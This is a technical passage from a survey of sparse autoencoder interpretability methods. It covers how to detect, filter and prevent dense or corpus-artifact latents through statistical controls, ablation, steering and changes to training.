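B's odds ratio is based on only three background documents, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 68. If those three documents had been missing from the sample, the ratio would have been infinite. The usual remedy, adding 0.5 to each of the four counts, would have given about 129. The interval for A is 1.2 to 2.1, so A really is somewhat more common in the target. It isn't distinctive of the target documents, but nothing in the comparison suggests it is an artifact.

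Zheng and colleagues used a related weighting without a separate background corpus. In the version of their method that groups documents into clusters, latent $i$ gets a weight in cluster $k$ proportional to

$$\text{tf}_{k,i}\,\log\!\Big(1 + \frac{A}{\text{tf}_i}\Big),$$

where $\text{tf}_{k,i}$ is the latent's count in the cluster, $\text{tf}_i$ is its count over all clusters and $A$ is the average count of all latents per cluster. If $A$ is 10,000, a latent with a total count of 200,000 has its cluster count multiplied by 0.05, and one with a total of 1,000 has it multiplied by 2.4. The frequent latent stays in the model and can still rank highly in a cluster where it is exceptionally common.

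Comparing against background text effectively lowers the ranking of latents for punctuation, position and common grammar, but it also lowers the ranking of latents for real, widespread subjects. For example, a study of anger in product reviews would lose its anger latent if the background consisted of equally angry forum posts.

The most serious weakness of the odds ratio is its sensitivity to corpus boilerplate. If every target document ends with the same copyright notice, the latent for that notice will have the highest odds ratio. Removing duplicated passages before counting helps, as does drawing the background documents from the same source, such as other sections of the same newspapers. The background documents should be about as long as the target documents, since a longer document has more chances to activate any latent.

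### Regression on nuisance variables

Many suspected artifacts have a simple explanation, such as position in the text, the identity of the current token, the length of the text or its source. A regression measures how much of an atom's activity these variables explain. For latent $i$ on token $t$, one can fit

$$z_i(x_t) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{position}_t + \beta_2\,\text{length}_t + \gamma_{\text{token}(t)} + \delta_{\text{source}(t)} + \varepsilon_t,$$

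where $\gamma$ has one value for each token in the vocabulary, $\delta$ has one for each source, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part that the variables leave unexplained. The share of variance explained should come from text that took no part in the fit, because a token that occurs only once in the fitted text can always be matched perfectly.

It then helps to add the supposed concept as a predictor. Suppose a researcher has labelled a latent "legal language", and the nuisance variables explain 70% of its variance. If adding human ratings of how legal each passage is raises this to 72%, the label adds almost nothing. If it rises to 90%, the ratings explain two thirds of the remaining variance, and the label is worth keeping even though particular words explain most of the activity.

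This share has no accepted cut-off. The nearest published equivalents are the tests that Sun and colleagues used to classify dense latents, such as a rank correlation above 0.4 with position. A few latents passed two tests, most often those for distance from the start of the sentence and from the start of the paragraph. Sun and colleagues don't expect the tests to be perfect. When two nuisance variables rise and fall together, regression can't distinguish which one the latent tracks.

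Working with images, Witte and colleagues reversed this idea by predicting the scanning protocol from all the latents at once and removing those with the largest weights. This is faster than a separate regression for each latent, but if two latents carry the same scanner information, the classifier may give most of the weight to one, and the other will not be removed. Selecting latents with an L1 penalty causes a similar problem. The 2026 study of textual effects therefore fitted the classifier several times with different numbers of candidate latents and ranked each latent by its median position across these fits.

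When position or token identity explains much of a latent's variance, the label is wrong more often than the latent is. If position explains a latent, then "position" is its correct label, and the model may well need the latent. The refusal-related latents in the chat SAE for Qwen would also fail a strict test on token identity, because they are active on template tokens. A better test is to hold the token constant and compare their activations on harmful and harmless requests.

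When a nuisance variable is hard to measure, paired texts can be used instead. In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) trained a dictionary on both paraphrase pairs and pairs of texts that differ slightly in meaning. The same pairs could also be used to test a trained dictionary. If an atom's activation changes as much when a sentence is reworded as when its meaning changes, the atom probably doesn't represent a concept, though it may represent style.

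### Agreement between runs

An atom that exists only because of its random initialization should disappear when the dictionary is retrained with a different seed. To measure how often this happens, Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest average similarity. They paired the latents separately by encoder vector and by decoder vector. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

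This rule gave the 30% overlap for Llama 3 8B. The overlap was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Training nine SAEs on the smaller model still left about 35% of the latents in an average SAE without a counterpart in any of the other eight.

A filter that required a match in a second run would delete 70% of the Llama dictionary, including many interpretable latents. One latent without a counterpart responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 when a language model used it to identify active passages. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and a vague explanation. Shared latents did score better on average, so agreement between runs is some evidence of quality.

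The share of matches also depends on the training settings. It fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or a larger $k$, and rose when they trained for longer. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty had a larger share of matches than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. A fixed rule for removing unmatched atoms would remove more from a large TopK dictionary than from a small L1 dictionary of the same model, even if both were equally faithful to the model.

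Two runs give a poor estimate of how often a latent would reappear, because it either has a match or doesn't. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* gives a better estimate from 96 TopK SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Most latents reappeared in nearly all runs or almost none, and the average reappearance rate was about 75%.

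Setting stable latents to zero harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than setting four times as many unstable ones to zero. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, but the factor of four more than made up for this difference. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones.

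Unstable latents do recur as a group, since a classifier trained to recognise them by their decoder vectors in one SAE did almost as well in another. Suppose a feature of the model fills three dimensions, and one SAE covers them with three perpendicular atoms. Another SAE may have an atom midway between these three, with a similarity of $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ to each. That atom would fail the 0.7 cut-off even though both dictionaries cover the same space. An unstable atom is therefore a poor unit to name, but deleting it can remove part of a real feature. Comparing the subspaces that groups of atoms span would avoid this mistake.

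Agreement between runs is informative only if the runs are independent. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same random seed. The similarity that Sun and colleagues found between layers in those SAEs is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the SAEs had been initialised separately.

### Agreement between corpora

Retraining the dictionary on different text tests for corpus skew, which repeated runs on the same text can't reveal. But many latents lack a match even when only the random initialization changes, so one missing match in a dictionary trained on new text is almost no evidence of corpus skew.

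Training several SAEs on each corpus shows more clearly whether a latent depends on the training text. If a latent reappears in seven of eight further SAEs trained on the original corpus and in none of eight trained on another, it very probably does. Such a latent is not necessarily an artifact. A filter that kept only latents common to chat and web text would have discarded the best latents for Qwen's refusal direction. The second corpus should therefore contain the concept reasonably often, but in a different format or from a different source.

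Testing an existing dictionary on different text takes less compute than training sixteen SAEs. If a description based on news articles also predicts the latent's activity in court records and forum posts, it is unlikely to be an artifact of one corpus. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* goes further by reinterpreting each atom on the texts under study, as a distribution over their words. This avoids reusing a description that fits only the original corpus, but the new description can reflect the skew of the new texts.

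Neither test detects artifacts caused by text that all the corpora share. Much web text comes from overlapping sources, so a widely copied licence could produce the same latent in dictionaries trained on two supposedly different collections.

### Controls from random networks and shuffled data

The previous filters do not specify how good a score has to be. A control provides a threshold by showing what scores arise when there is nothing to find.

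For descriptions, the control can be an SAE trained on a copy of the model with random weights, or an SAE with some parts frozen at random values, as Korznikov and colleagues did. If 5% of control latents score above 0.9, a score of 0.85 is not enough to conclude that a latent in the real SAE reflects anything the model learned. The latent may still be a real feature. For example, latents for single tokens score well in random networks, but a trained model also needs to represent which token it is reading.

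When latents are chosen because they distinguish two groups of texts, shuffling the texts' labels is a check that takes less compute. With 16,384 latents and a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, about 819 would seem to distinguish two groups that don't differ. To correct for this, one can shuffle the labels 1,000 times and record the best latent's score each time. A latent's score with the true labels then has to beat 95% of those best scores.

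*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a more elaborate control called a knockoff. For every latent, the method creates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but no information about the label beyond what they contain. Let $W_j$ be the importance of latent $j$ for predicting the label minus the importance of its copy. A useless latent is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of clear losses gives an estimate of the number of lucky wins. The standard rule selects all latents with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest positive threshold that satisfies

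$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge \tau\}} \le q.$$

$q$ is the average share of false discoveries that the researcher will tolerate. If 50 latents exceed their copies by at least $\tau$ and four fall short by at least $\tau$, the ratio is $(4 + 1)/50 = 0.1$, which just meets the limit for $q = 0.1$.

Creating the copies requires estimating how all the latents vary together, which is impractical for tens of thousands of them. The study therefore starts with the latents with the highest average activation, which favours frequent ones. For example, a latent active on 30% of inputs with a coefficient of 1 averages 0.3, while one active on 0.1% with a coefficient of 20 averages 0.02 and may never be tested, even if it identifies the concept perfectly.

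Neither shuffling nor knockoffs protect against a flawed dataset. The question-mark latent that Smith and colleagues found did separate their harmful requests from their harmless ones, so it would pass both tests. Shuffling labels only among texts of similar length, source and format controls for those differences, but not for any that the researcher overlooked.

### Ablation and steering

A filter based only on activity can't show whether the model uses an atom. A causal test involves changing the atom, either by setting its coefficient to zero (ablation) or by steering, and observing the result.

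A cut-off based on a latent's average effect over all tokens can mislead. If removing a latent raises the loss by 1 on the tokens where it is active, but these are only 0.01% of all tokens, the average loss rises by 0.0001. If removing a dense latent raises the loss by only 0.01 on the 30% of tokens where it is active, the average rises by 0.003, which is 30 times as much. Researchers should report the effect per active token alongside the overall effect.

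An ablation can also fail because it uses the wrong prompt. In a preliminary note from May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner of Anthropic describe two transcoder features that both seemed to represent green. The features had similar top examples and promoted similar tokens, and both were active when the model answered a question about the colour of grass. Inhibiting the second changed the answer from green to red, while inhibiting the first had no effect. A filter based on this prompt would have removed the first feature. But when the researchers asked for the hexadecimal code for green, inhibiting the first feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

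The two differed in their connections to later features. The first led to features for colour codes, and the second to features for colour names. To test whether such connections help in general, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which could steer the model on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the position of the right one from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random guessing would average 0.5.

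| Information about each feature | Average position |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Top examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, the improvement from 0.457 to 0.381 moves the right feature from an average rank of 2.8 to 2.5. This is a small gain from only ten groups, and the researchers chose groups in which the usual descriptions were nearly useless. Downstream connections can help researchers decide which features to test, but they still need to test them.

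For steering, the 2026 study of textual effects offers a score that researchers can apply to many latents. The study generated texts at 25 steering strengths, measured how closely the model's activations lined up with the latent's decoder vector, and fitted a straight line to the measurements. The score multiplies the line's slope by the range of the measurements, divides by their average distance from the line, and multiplies by a rating of the texts' coherence. A latent scores high if stronger steering has a proportionally stronger effect and the text stays coherent.

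The researchers left out latents with very low scores. In the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the average score was 1.16 at layer 9, 4.20 at layer 20 and 2.25 at layer 31, so a single minimum score for all layers would mostly remove latents from early layers. The score is also measured against the latent's own direction, so it can show that steering works without showing that the description is right.

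Ablation can show that an atom has effects its label doesn't mention. *A is for Absorption* ablated the other latents on the token *short*, where the *S* latent was inactive, and found that latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. To test whether the letter direction found by a linear probe was responsible, the paper removed that direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation. It concluded that the more specific latent had absorbed the letter feature, which lets the SAE represent *short* with one fewer active latent. A regression on token identity would have made latent 1085 look like merely a detector for one word.

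Some uses of a dictionary don't require causal tests. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* argues that an SAE's features are thematic components rather than directions for steering. Someone who only wants to sort documents by subject can keep a latent that sorts them well, even if steering with it doesn't change the model's behaviour.

### A procedure for sorting the atoms

The steps below are ordered from least to most effort. Their cut-offs are starting points, and the early steps are mainly for choosing which atoms need closer study. Atoms that are set aside stay in the SAE, but their labels should not be used as evidence for any conclusion.

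1. **Fix the question and the text.** Decide whether the atoms should describe the model or a collection of documents. Remove duplicated passages from the text used for reading examples, and hold some text back for the final tests.
2. **Measure frequency** on broad text and on the texts under study. Remove atoms that are never active in a large sample of both. Set aside atoms with fewer than about 15 examples, and atoms above 10% until someone has examined them individually. Treat an antipodal pair as one line.
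3. **Regress the activity on nuisance variables.** If they explain most of it, rename the atom after them. Set it aside if the question is about content.
4. **Write a description from the whole activation range**, and test its precision and recall on held-back text from at least two sources. Strike descriptions that do no better than those from a random control.
5. **Compare with a background corpus** if the question is about a particular collection. Set aside atoms that are about as common in both.
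6. **Check the atoms that matter most.** For each atom that supports a main conclusion, look for it or its subspace in other runs. If the conclusion is about the model, also ablate or steer the atom on prompts that should need it.
7. **Assign the final marks.** Keep an atom if its description has held up and, for claims about the model, if its effects agree with the description. Remove it if no description or nuisance variable explains it and ablation has no effect, either alone or together with similar atoms. Set aside everything else.

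The last step ablates copies of a latent together because, if only one is removed, the other can still produce the same effect. These rules keep the Arabic-script latent from Bricken and colleagues. Nanda's ultra-low-frequency latents are good candidates for removal, since deleting all of them barely changed the SAE's performance. Atom 7541 loses the label "Greta Van Fleet" and is set aside because steering shows that it has an effect nobody can yet describe in general terms. A licence latent can be kept when studying the model but should be excluded when studying the documents' subjects.

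A published analysis should give the number of atoms that each step removed or set aside, the cut-offs, and the text and number of tokens used to measure the frequencies. It should also give those atoms' share of total activity, which can be large even when the atoms are few. If atoms have been deleted from the SAE itself, readers need the reconstruction error and the model's loss before and after the deletion. The researchers should repeat the main analysis with the set-aside atoms included, and publish both results if they differ.

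## Changing training so that fewer artifacts form

If an artifact never forms, it doesn't have to be filtered out later, and the other latents can adjust to its absence during training. Researchers have tried to prevent artifacts by changing the loss, the training data and the design of the SAE. They have measured reconstruction error much more often than the number of artifacts that remain.

### A penalty on high frequencies

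The standard L0 penalty depends on the sum of the latents' frequencies and ignores how activity is spread among them. In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, part of the 2025 notes by Smith and colleagues, Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith added a term for the squared frequencies:

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{p}_i \Big(1 + \frac{\hat{p}_i}{p_0}\Big).$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the frequency of latent $i$ in the current training batch, and $p_0$ is a frequency scale that the researcher chooses. Well below $p_0$, the penalty is almost the same as the L0 penalty. Well above it, the penalty grows with the square of the frequency. With $p_0 = 0.1$, the costs are:

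| Latents | L0 penalty | With the squared term |
|---|---|---|
| One active on 0.1% of tokens | $0.001\lambda$ | $0.00101\lambda$ |
| One active on 30% of tokens | $0.3\lambda$ | $1.2\lambda$ |
| Ten active on 3% each | $0.3\lambda$ | $0.39\lambda$ |
| 300 active on 0.1% each | $0.3\lambda$ | $0.303\lambda$ |

The penalty on the rare latent is 1% higher than before, and the penalty on the dense one is four times as high. The difference is larger for each additional activation, which adds $\lambda(1 + 2p_i/p_0)$ to the penalty, or $1.02\lambda$ for the rare latent and $7\lambda$ for the dense one. The dense latent's component therefore has to be about 2.6 times ($\sqrt{7}$) as large as under the L0 penalty to be worth including.

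A simpler penalty would use only the squares, but the researchers advise against it because it barely penalises rare latents. For a fixed average frequency, minimising the sum of squares means minimising the variance of the frequencies, so both dense and rare latents would disappear and the rest would crowd around the average. The linear term keeps a normal penalty on rare latents.

The researchers tested their penalty on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with about 131,000 latents and instruction data. The penalty removed most of the high-frequency latents and left the rest of the histogram's shape largely unchanged. At a given L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU SAE but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

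The effect on interpretability was less clear. When the researchers weighted all latents equally, JumpReLU SAEs scored slightly below TopK and Gated SAEs, with or without the new penalty. When they weighted latents by frequency, the new penalty usually gave better scores than the standard one, although Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0. Beyond a certain point, the weighted scores for the new penalty rose with L0, and the researchers had no good explanation. Some relatively frequent latents remained under the new penalty and were interpretable.

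### The objection that the penalty only splits latents

A commenter on the post objected that frequent latents might be basis directions for dense subspaces of the model. Such latents would be active often and look uninterpretable. Splitting them into rarer latents could raise interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from the model's own features.

The table shows why an SAE might do this. Replacing one latent that fires 30% of the time with ten that each fire 3% of the time leaves L0 unchanged but reduces the new penalty by two thirds. Suppose the model uses one direction to track how far a token is from the start of its sentence. A penalised SAE could split this direction into separate latents for sentence position in recipes, court rulings and so on. Each latent would have a specific label, but none would show that the model uses the same direction in all these kinds of text.

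Weighting by frequency doesn't solve the problem. If the pieces were as hard to describe as the original latent, the weighted average would stay the same, because their frequencies add up to that latent's frequency. A better weighted score therefore suggests the pieces are easier to describe, but the model may still not distinguish between them.

The researchers replied that something like this was plausible and that they were offering a proof of concept, not a method they considered superior. They had already warned in their post that the penalty might turn one uninterpretable latent into several rarer, equally uninterpretable ones, and that Gated SAEs might do the same. They had not tested the new SAEs extensively on tasks such as steering.

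The commenter also called the penalty ad hoc, whereas the usual sparsity penalty at least relates to describing the activations as briefly as possible. Someone replied that ad hoc training methods often work well if the evaluation measures what researchers care about. The commenter agreed but doubted that automated interpretability scores measure this reliably.

Deng and colleagues found that hundreds of sparse latents can carry overlapping copies of dense content, which makes the objection more credible. A direct test would train SAEs with and without the penalty on the same activations, pick a dense latent from the unpenalised SAE, and count how many latents in the other SAE reconstruct the same line. If dozens of them did so, each on different inputs, the penalty would have split the latent. The post doesn't report such a test.

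### Later dictionaries

Google DeepMind nevertheless used a modified version of the penalty in Gemma Scope 2. The main penalty there, as McDougall and colleagues describe it, keeps the number of active latents near a target $L^*$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\,\big(\|z\|_0 - L^*\big)^2,$$

where $\|z\|_0$ is the number of active latents. A second penalty applies specifically to high-frequency latents, and its aggressive form is what left none above 10%.

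The target may make splitting more likely. If dense latents would have made up 7.5 of the 100 latents active on an average token, suppressing them leaves a gap that the main penalty encourages other latents to fill. The frequency histogram can't show whether those other latents represent new features or pieces of the features that the dense latents would have represented.

Choosing a different architecture is a less reliable way to avoid dense latents. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) measured how often the densest latent was active in each of many SAEs. The median was 60% of tokens for TopK but at least 99% for ReLU, Gated and JumpReLU. Yet in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' comparison, Gated SAEs had fewer latents active on more than 10% of tokens than TopK SAEs. Evidently, an SAE can have few dense latents even if one of them is active on nearly every token.

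In the most extreme case, a JumpReLU SAE for a Pythia model, 10% of the latents were active on more than 90% of tokens. Even if the SAE had only 4,096 latents, an average of at least 368 would be active on each token. Failed training is a much more likely explanation than the model having hundreds of dense features.

### Rescaling the input or removing part of it

Changing the vectors before they enter the SAE could prevent some dense latents. The mildest change is to subtract the mean. The SAE's learned offset can already do this, so subtracting the mean beforehand only changes where training starts. It also leaves the variation around the mean, which antipodal pairs represent. McDougall and colleagues subtract a learned offset during training and divide all vectors by a fixed number so that their average squared length is 1. The division helps the same settings work across layers, but it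 doesn't change any direction's share of the variance. McDougall and colleagues don't report how either step affects dense latents.

Whitening is a stronger change that rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. In GPT-2 small, where Delisle and Tan found one direction with 97% of the variance, whitening would reduce that direction's share to 1/768, or about 0.13%. A latent for that direction would then reduce the error far less. But the variable it represents would still be present on just as many tokens, so whitening doesn't make a dense feature sparse. Whitening also stretches directions that barely vary, which may be mostly noise. For example, it would stretch a direction with one ten-thousandth of the average variance by a factor of 100.

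Whitening also makes atoms harder to use, because an atom learned from whitened vectors must be transformed back before anyone can steer the model with it, and this changes the angles between atoms. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) whitens the inputs for two SAE designs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and tests them on 113 classification tasks. Accuracy on these tasks can't show whether whitening reduced the number of dense latents.

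A more extreme change is to remove the top principal components before training. The best evidence that this could work is the retraining experiment by Sun and colleagues, although they removed the subspace that the dense latents span instead. The dictionary doesn't describe the removed directions, so researchers have to add the missing part back when they run the model with the SAE's reconstructions.

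### Leaving out special tokens

A start-of-text marker can dominate training if its vector is unusually long. If it is 30 times as long as an ordinary token's vector, its squared length is 900 times as large. The marker then accounts for 900 / (900 + 1,023), or 47%, of the total squared length in a text of 1,024 tokens, and 93% in a text of 64 tokens. Leaving the marker out of training lets the SAE fit ordinary text, but the SAE then doesn't learn to describe what the model does at the marker.

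The 2026 paper on natural gradient flow leaves out start-of-text and padding tokens, but doesn't compare the number of dense latents with and without them. McDougall and colleagues masked special tokens when they measured frequencies. Masking tokens only in the evaluation doesn't change the SAE, and a latent that is active only on those tokens would look dead.

Leaving out chat-template tokens is riskier. The best latents for Qwen's refusal direction were active on such tokens, and Smith and colleagues found similar evidence in Gemma. They trained linear classifiers to detect harmful requests, using either the highest value over all tokens or the value at a single position. Using only the marker that ends the user's turn worked about as well as the best method. An SAE trained without that marker would have no examples of a position where the model's information about the request is easy to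 find.

### Weighting and balancing the text

The other changes to the data aim to stop common material from taking most of the latents. Korznikov and colleagues measured this problem on artificial data with known features. Their SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features, and those were the most frequent ones. This result supports giving rare features more weight, but it doesn't show that any particular weighting helps.

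One option is to weight each token by its rarity, as Yun and colleagues did with BERT. In an SAE, this would reduce the benefit of learning latents for very common words. It would do little about a duplicated licence, which consists mostly of ordinary words, or about a latent for position in the text, which is active on common and rare tokens alike. The effect of this weighting on the number of artifacts is unknown.

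Removing duplicates helps prevent latents for repeated text such as the licence, because a latent for a single copy barely reduces the SAE's training loss. It doesn't change what the language model has learned, so a researcher studying the model's memory of boilerplate might want to keep the duplicates. None of the SAE comparisons above counted artifacts with and without duplicates in the same training text, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

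Balancing the sources of training text can help rare concepts get their own latents. Suppose chat makes up 1% of the text and a concept occurs once per 2,000 chat tokens. That is once per 200,000 tokens overall, which is too rare to get a latent in a dictionary with 16,384 live latents if the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet holds. If the share of chat rises to 20%, the concept occurs once per 10,000 tokens and would probably get a latent. But the share of all other text then falls from 99% to 80%, so the rarest concepts in that text may lose their latents.

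O'Neill and colleagues made the most extreme change to the training data, training their SAEs entirely on medical text. Smith and colleagues tested a milder change by continuing to train Gemma Scope SAEs on chat. This closed about half the gap between classifiers that use SAE latents and linear classifiers that read the model's activations directly. Training new SAEs entirely on chat was no better. Adding examples of the exact concept, the classifiers' own refusal prompts, to the chat data didn't help significantly, even when the researchers repeated them.

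Gemma Scope 2 uses the same approach for its chat models. McDougall and colleagues continued training the SAEs on user prompts from public collections, with responses generated by the Gemma model itself.

They also changed the loss for a few SAEs, which might reduce corpus artifacts without changing the text. After ordinary training, a short second phase penalised differences between the model's normal predictions and its predictions when it used the SAE's reconstructions. Under this loss, a latent for licence text is worth less if the model's predictions don't depend on it. But the loss still averages over the chosen text, so a feature that affects many predictions in an overrepresented source keeps its advantage. They don't report whether the second phase removed any artifacts.

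### A separate place for dense content

If some of the model's content really is dense, an SAE can have a part designed to represent it. The clearest example is Deng and colleagues' 24-dimensional channel, which reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. The channel has to be small, because an SAE that could pass its whole input straight to its output would reconstruct every vector perfectly without using its latents.

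A transcoder can have a much larger bypass, because its output differs from its input. McDougall and colleagues added a full linear map from the input $x$ to the output of some of their transcoders:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\, x.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ can represent any linear part of the computation, which leaves the latents to represent the rest. Adding the matrix lowered the reconstruction error at the same L0. On an example prompt, it also reduced the number of latents needed to account for a given share of the influence on the model's prediction. McDougall and colleagues didn't measure how $W_{\text{skip}}$ affected dense latents. If a transcoder has few of them, the dense content may have moved into $W_{\text{skip}}$, which is no easier to interpret than a dense latent.

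A Matryoshka SAE keeps broad features in the dictionary but groups them in the early latents. Its loss requires the first block of latents to reconstruct the input on its own, then the first two blocks together, and so on. The early latents therefore have to cover what helps reconstruction most across all the text. The LessWrong post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* describes SAEs whose first block has 128 latents and predicts that these will represent the most frequent concepts.

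The post also predicts that more of the dense latents will be meaningful, because absorption by more specific latents should be less of a problem. Its example is a dense latent in Gemma 2 2B that very noisily marks prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, which is little evidence that the prediction holds in general. The post says these dense latents may suffer from hedging, in which a latent mixes several correlated features because the block is too small to separate them.

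### Signed latents

An SAE that allowed negative coefficients would not need antipodal pairs. The sparse coding that Arora and colleagues used for word vectors already allows them, but standard SAEs have a restriction to nonnegative values. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, removed it from a Gated SAE. Let $t_i$ be the position of the input along the latent's decoder vector, measured from the offset, and let $\pi_i$ be a rescaled and shifted copy of $t_i$. In the simplest version, which the researchers recommend, the coefficient is

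$$z_i = \begin{cases} \text{ReLU}(g_i t_i + b_i) & \text{if } \pi_i > \delta_i, \\ -\text{ReLU}(-g_i t_i + b_i) & \text{if } \pi_i < -\delta_i, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where the SAE learns the scale $g_i$, the shift $b_i$ and the threshold $\delta_i$. With $g_i = 1$, $b_i = 0$, $\pi_i = t_i$ and $\delta_i = 0.5$, positions of 2, 0.3 and −2 give coefficients of 2, 0 and −2.

Wieciech and colleagues compared 16,384 signed latents with 32,768 ordinary Gated latents at three places in each of two small models, Pythia 1B and SmolLM3 3B. At an L0 of 64, the share of variance explained differed by −0.8 to +2.2 percentage points, and the share of dead latents was 35 to 82 points lower with signed latents.

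Much of that reduction came from using a smaller dictionary, at least in the residual stream, where Sun and colleagues studied dense latents. Compared with a Gated SAE of the same size, signed latents reduced the share of dead latents in the residual stream by only 2 percentage points in Pythia and increased it by 10 in SmolLM3. The gains at equal size were much larger for the outputs of the feedforward and attention layers. At 32,768 latents, some signed SAEs for SmolLM3's residual stream also collapsed during training and reconstructed worse than a constant guess. Resetting the thresholds of dead latents prevented this collapse.

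The experiments don't show whether signed latents reduce the number of dense latents. If two opposite latents are each active on 20% of tokens and never at the same time, the signed latent that replaces them is active on 40%. The dictionary then has one dense latent instead of two, and L0 stays the same. If the two latents were each active on only 6% of tokens, neither would be dense, but the signed latent would be active on 12%, above the usual 10% cut-off.

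Signed latents are not necessarily easier to label either. In an audit that hid which SAE each latent came from, the judge could seldom name opposite meanings for the two sides of a signed latent, or for the two latents in a nearly antipodal Gated SAE pair. One signed latent, for example, responds to a school-reform group called Parent Revolution on one side and to media owned by Rupert Murdoch on the other. A signed latent can be useful for steering even if no single label covers both sides. In experiments that changed the model's activations, a single signed latent worked as a control in both directions, whereas a pair of supposedly opposite Gated latents did not.

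### Averaging over whole turns

Dense latents for syntax or position make it harder to tell what a whole conversation is about. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson of the Anthropic Fellows Program averaged the residual stream over the tokens in each conversation turn and trained an SAE on the averages. For a 200-token turn and an L0 of 50, this gives 50 active latents to read instead of 10,000 activations.

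Averaging over the tokens in a turn should weaken anything that changes from token to token. If the difference between content words and grammatical words varied independently across 200 tokens, averaging would reduce its standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{200}$, or about 7%, of the single-token value. A topic that runs through the whole turn would keep its full strength.

The researchers trained ordinary and turn-averaged SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, using LMSYS-Chat-1M. In one conversation, the user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant answers 95. The strongest latents in the ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while those in the turn-averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

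Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the turn-averaged latents with the ordinary ones on a set of turns. It chose the turn-averaged latents as the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. When it had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the turn-averaged latents and 95% of the time with the ordinary ones, which often identify exact words. The turn-averaged latents are better for an overview and worse for details, as one would expect from averaging.

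This comparison doesn't test for dense latents or corpus artifacts, and averaging could introduce artifacts of its own. If each turn contains five template markers, they make up 10% of the average in a turn of 50 tokens but 1% in a turn of 500. A latent could then track turn length and look like a latent for brief answers. Frequency here also counts turns instead of tokens, so the 10% convention for dense latents doesn't carry over. A latent for programming questions could be active on 15% of turns because 15% of the conversations are about programming.
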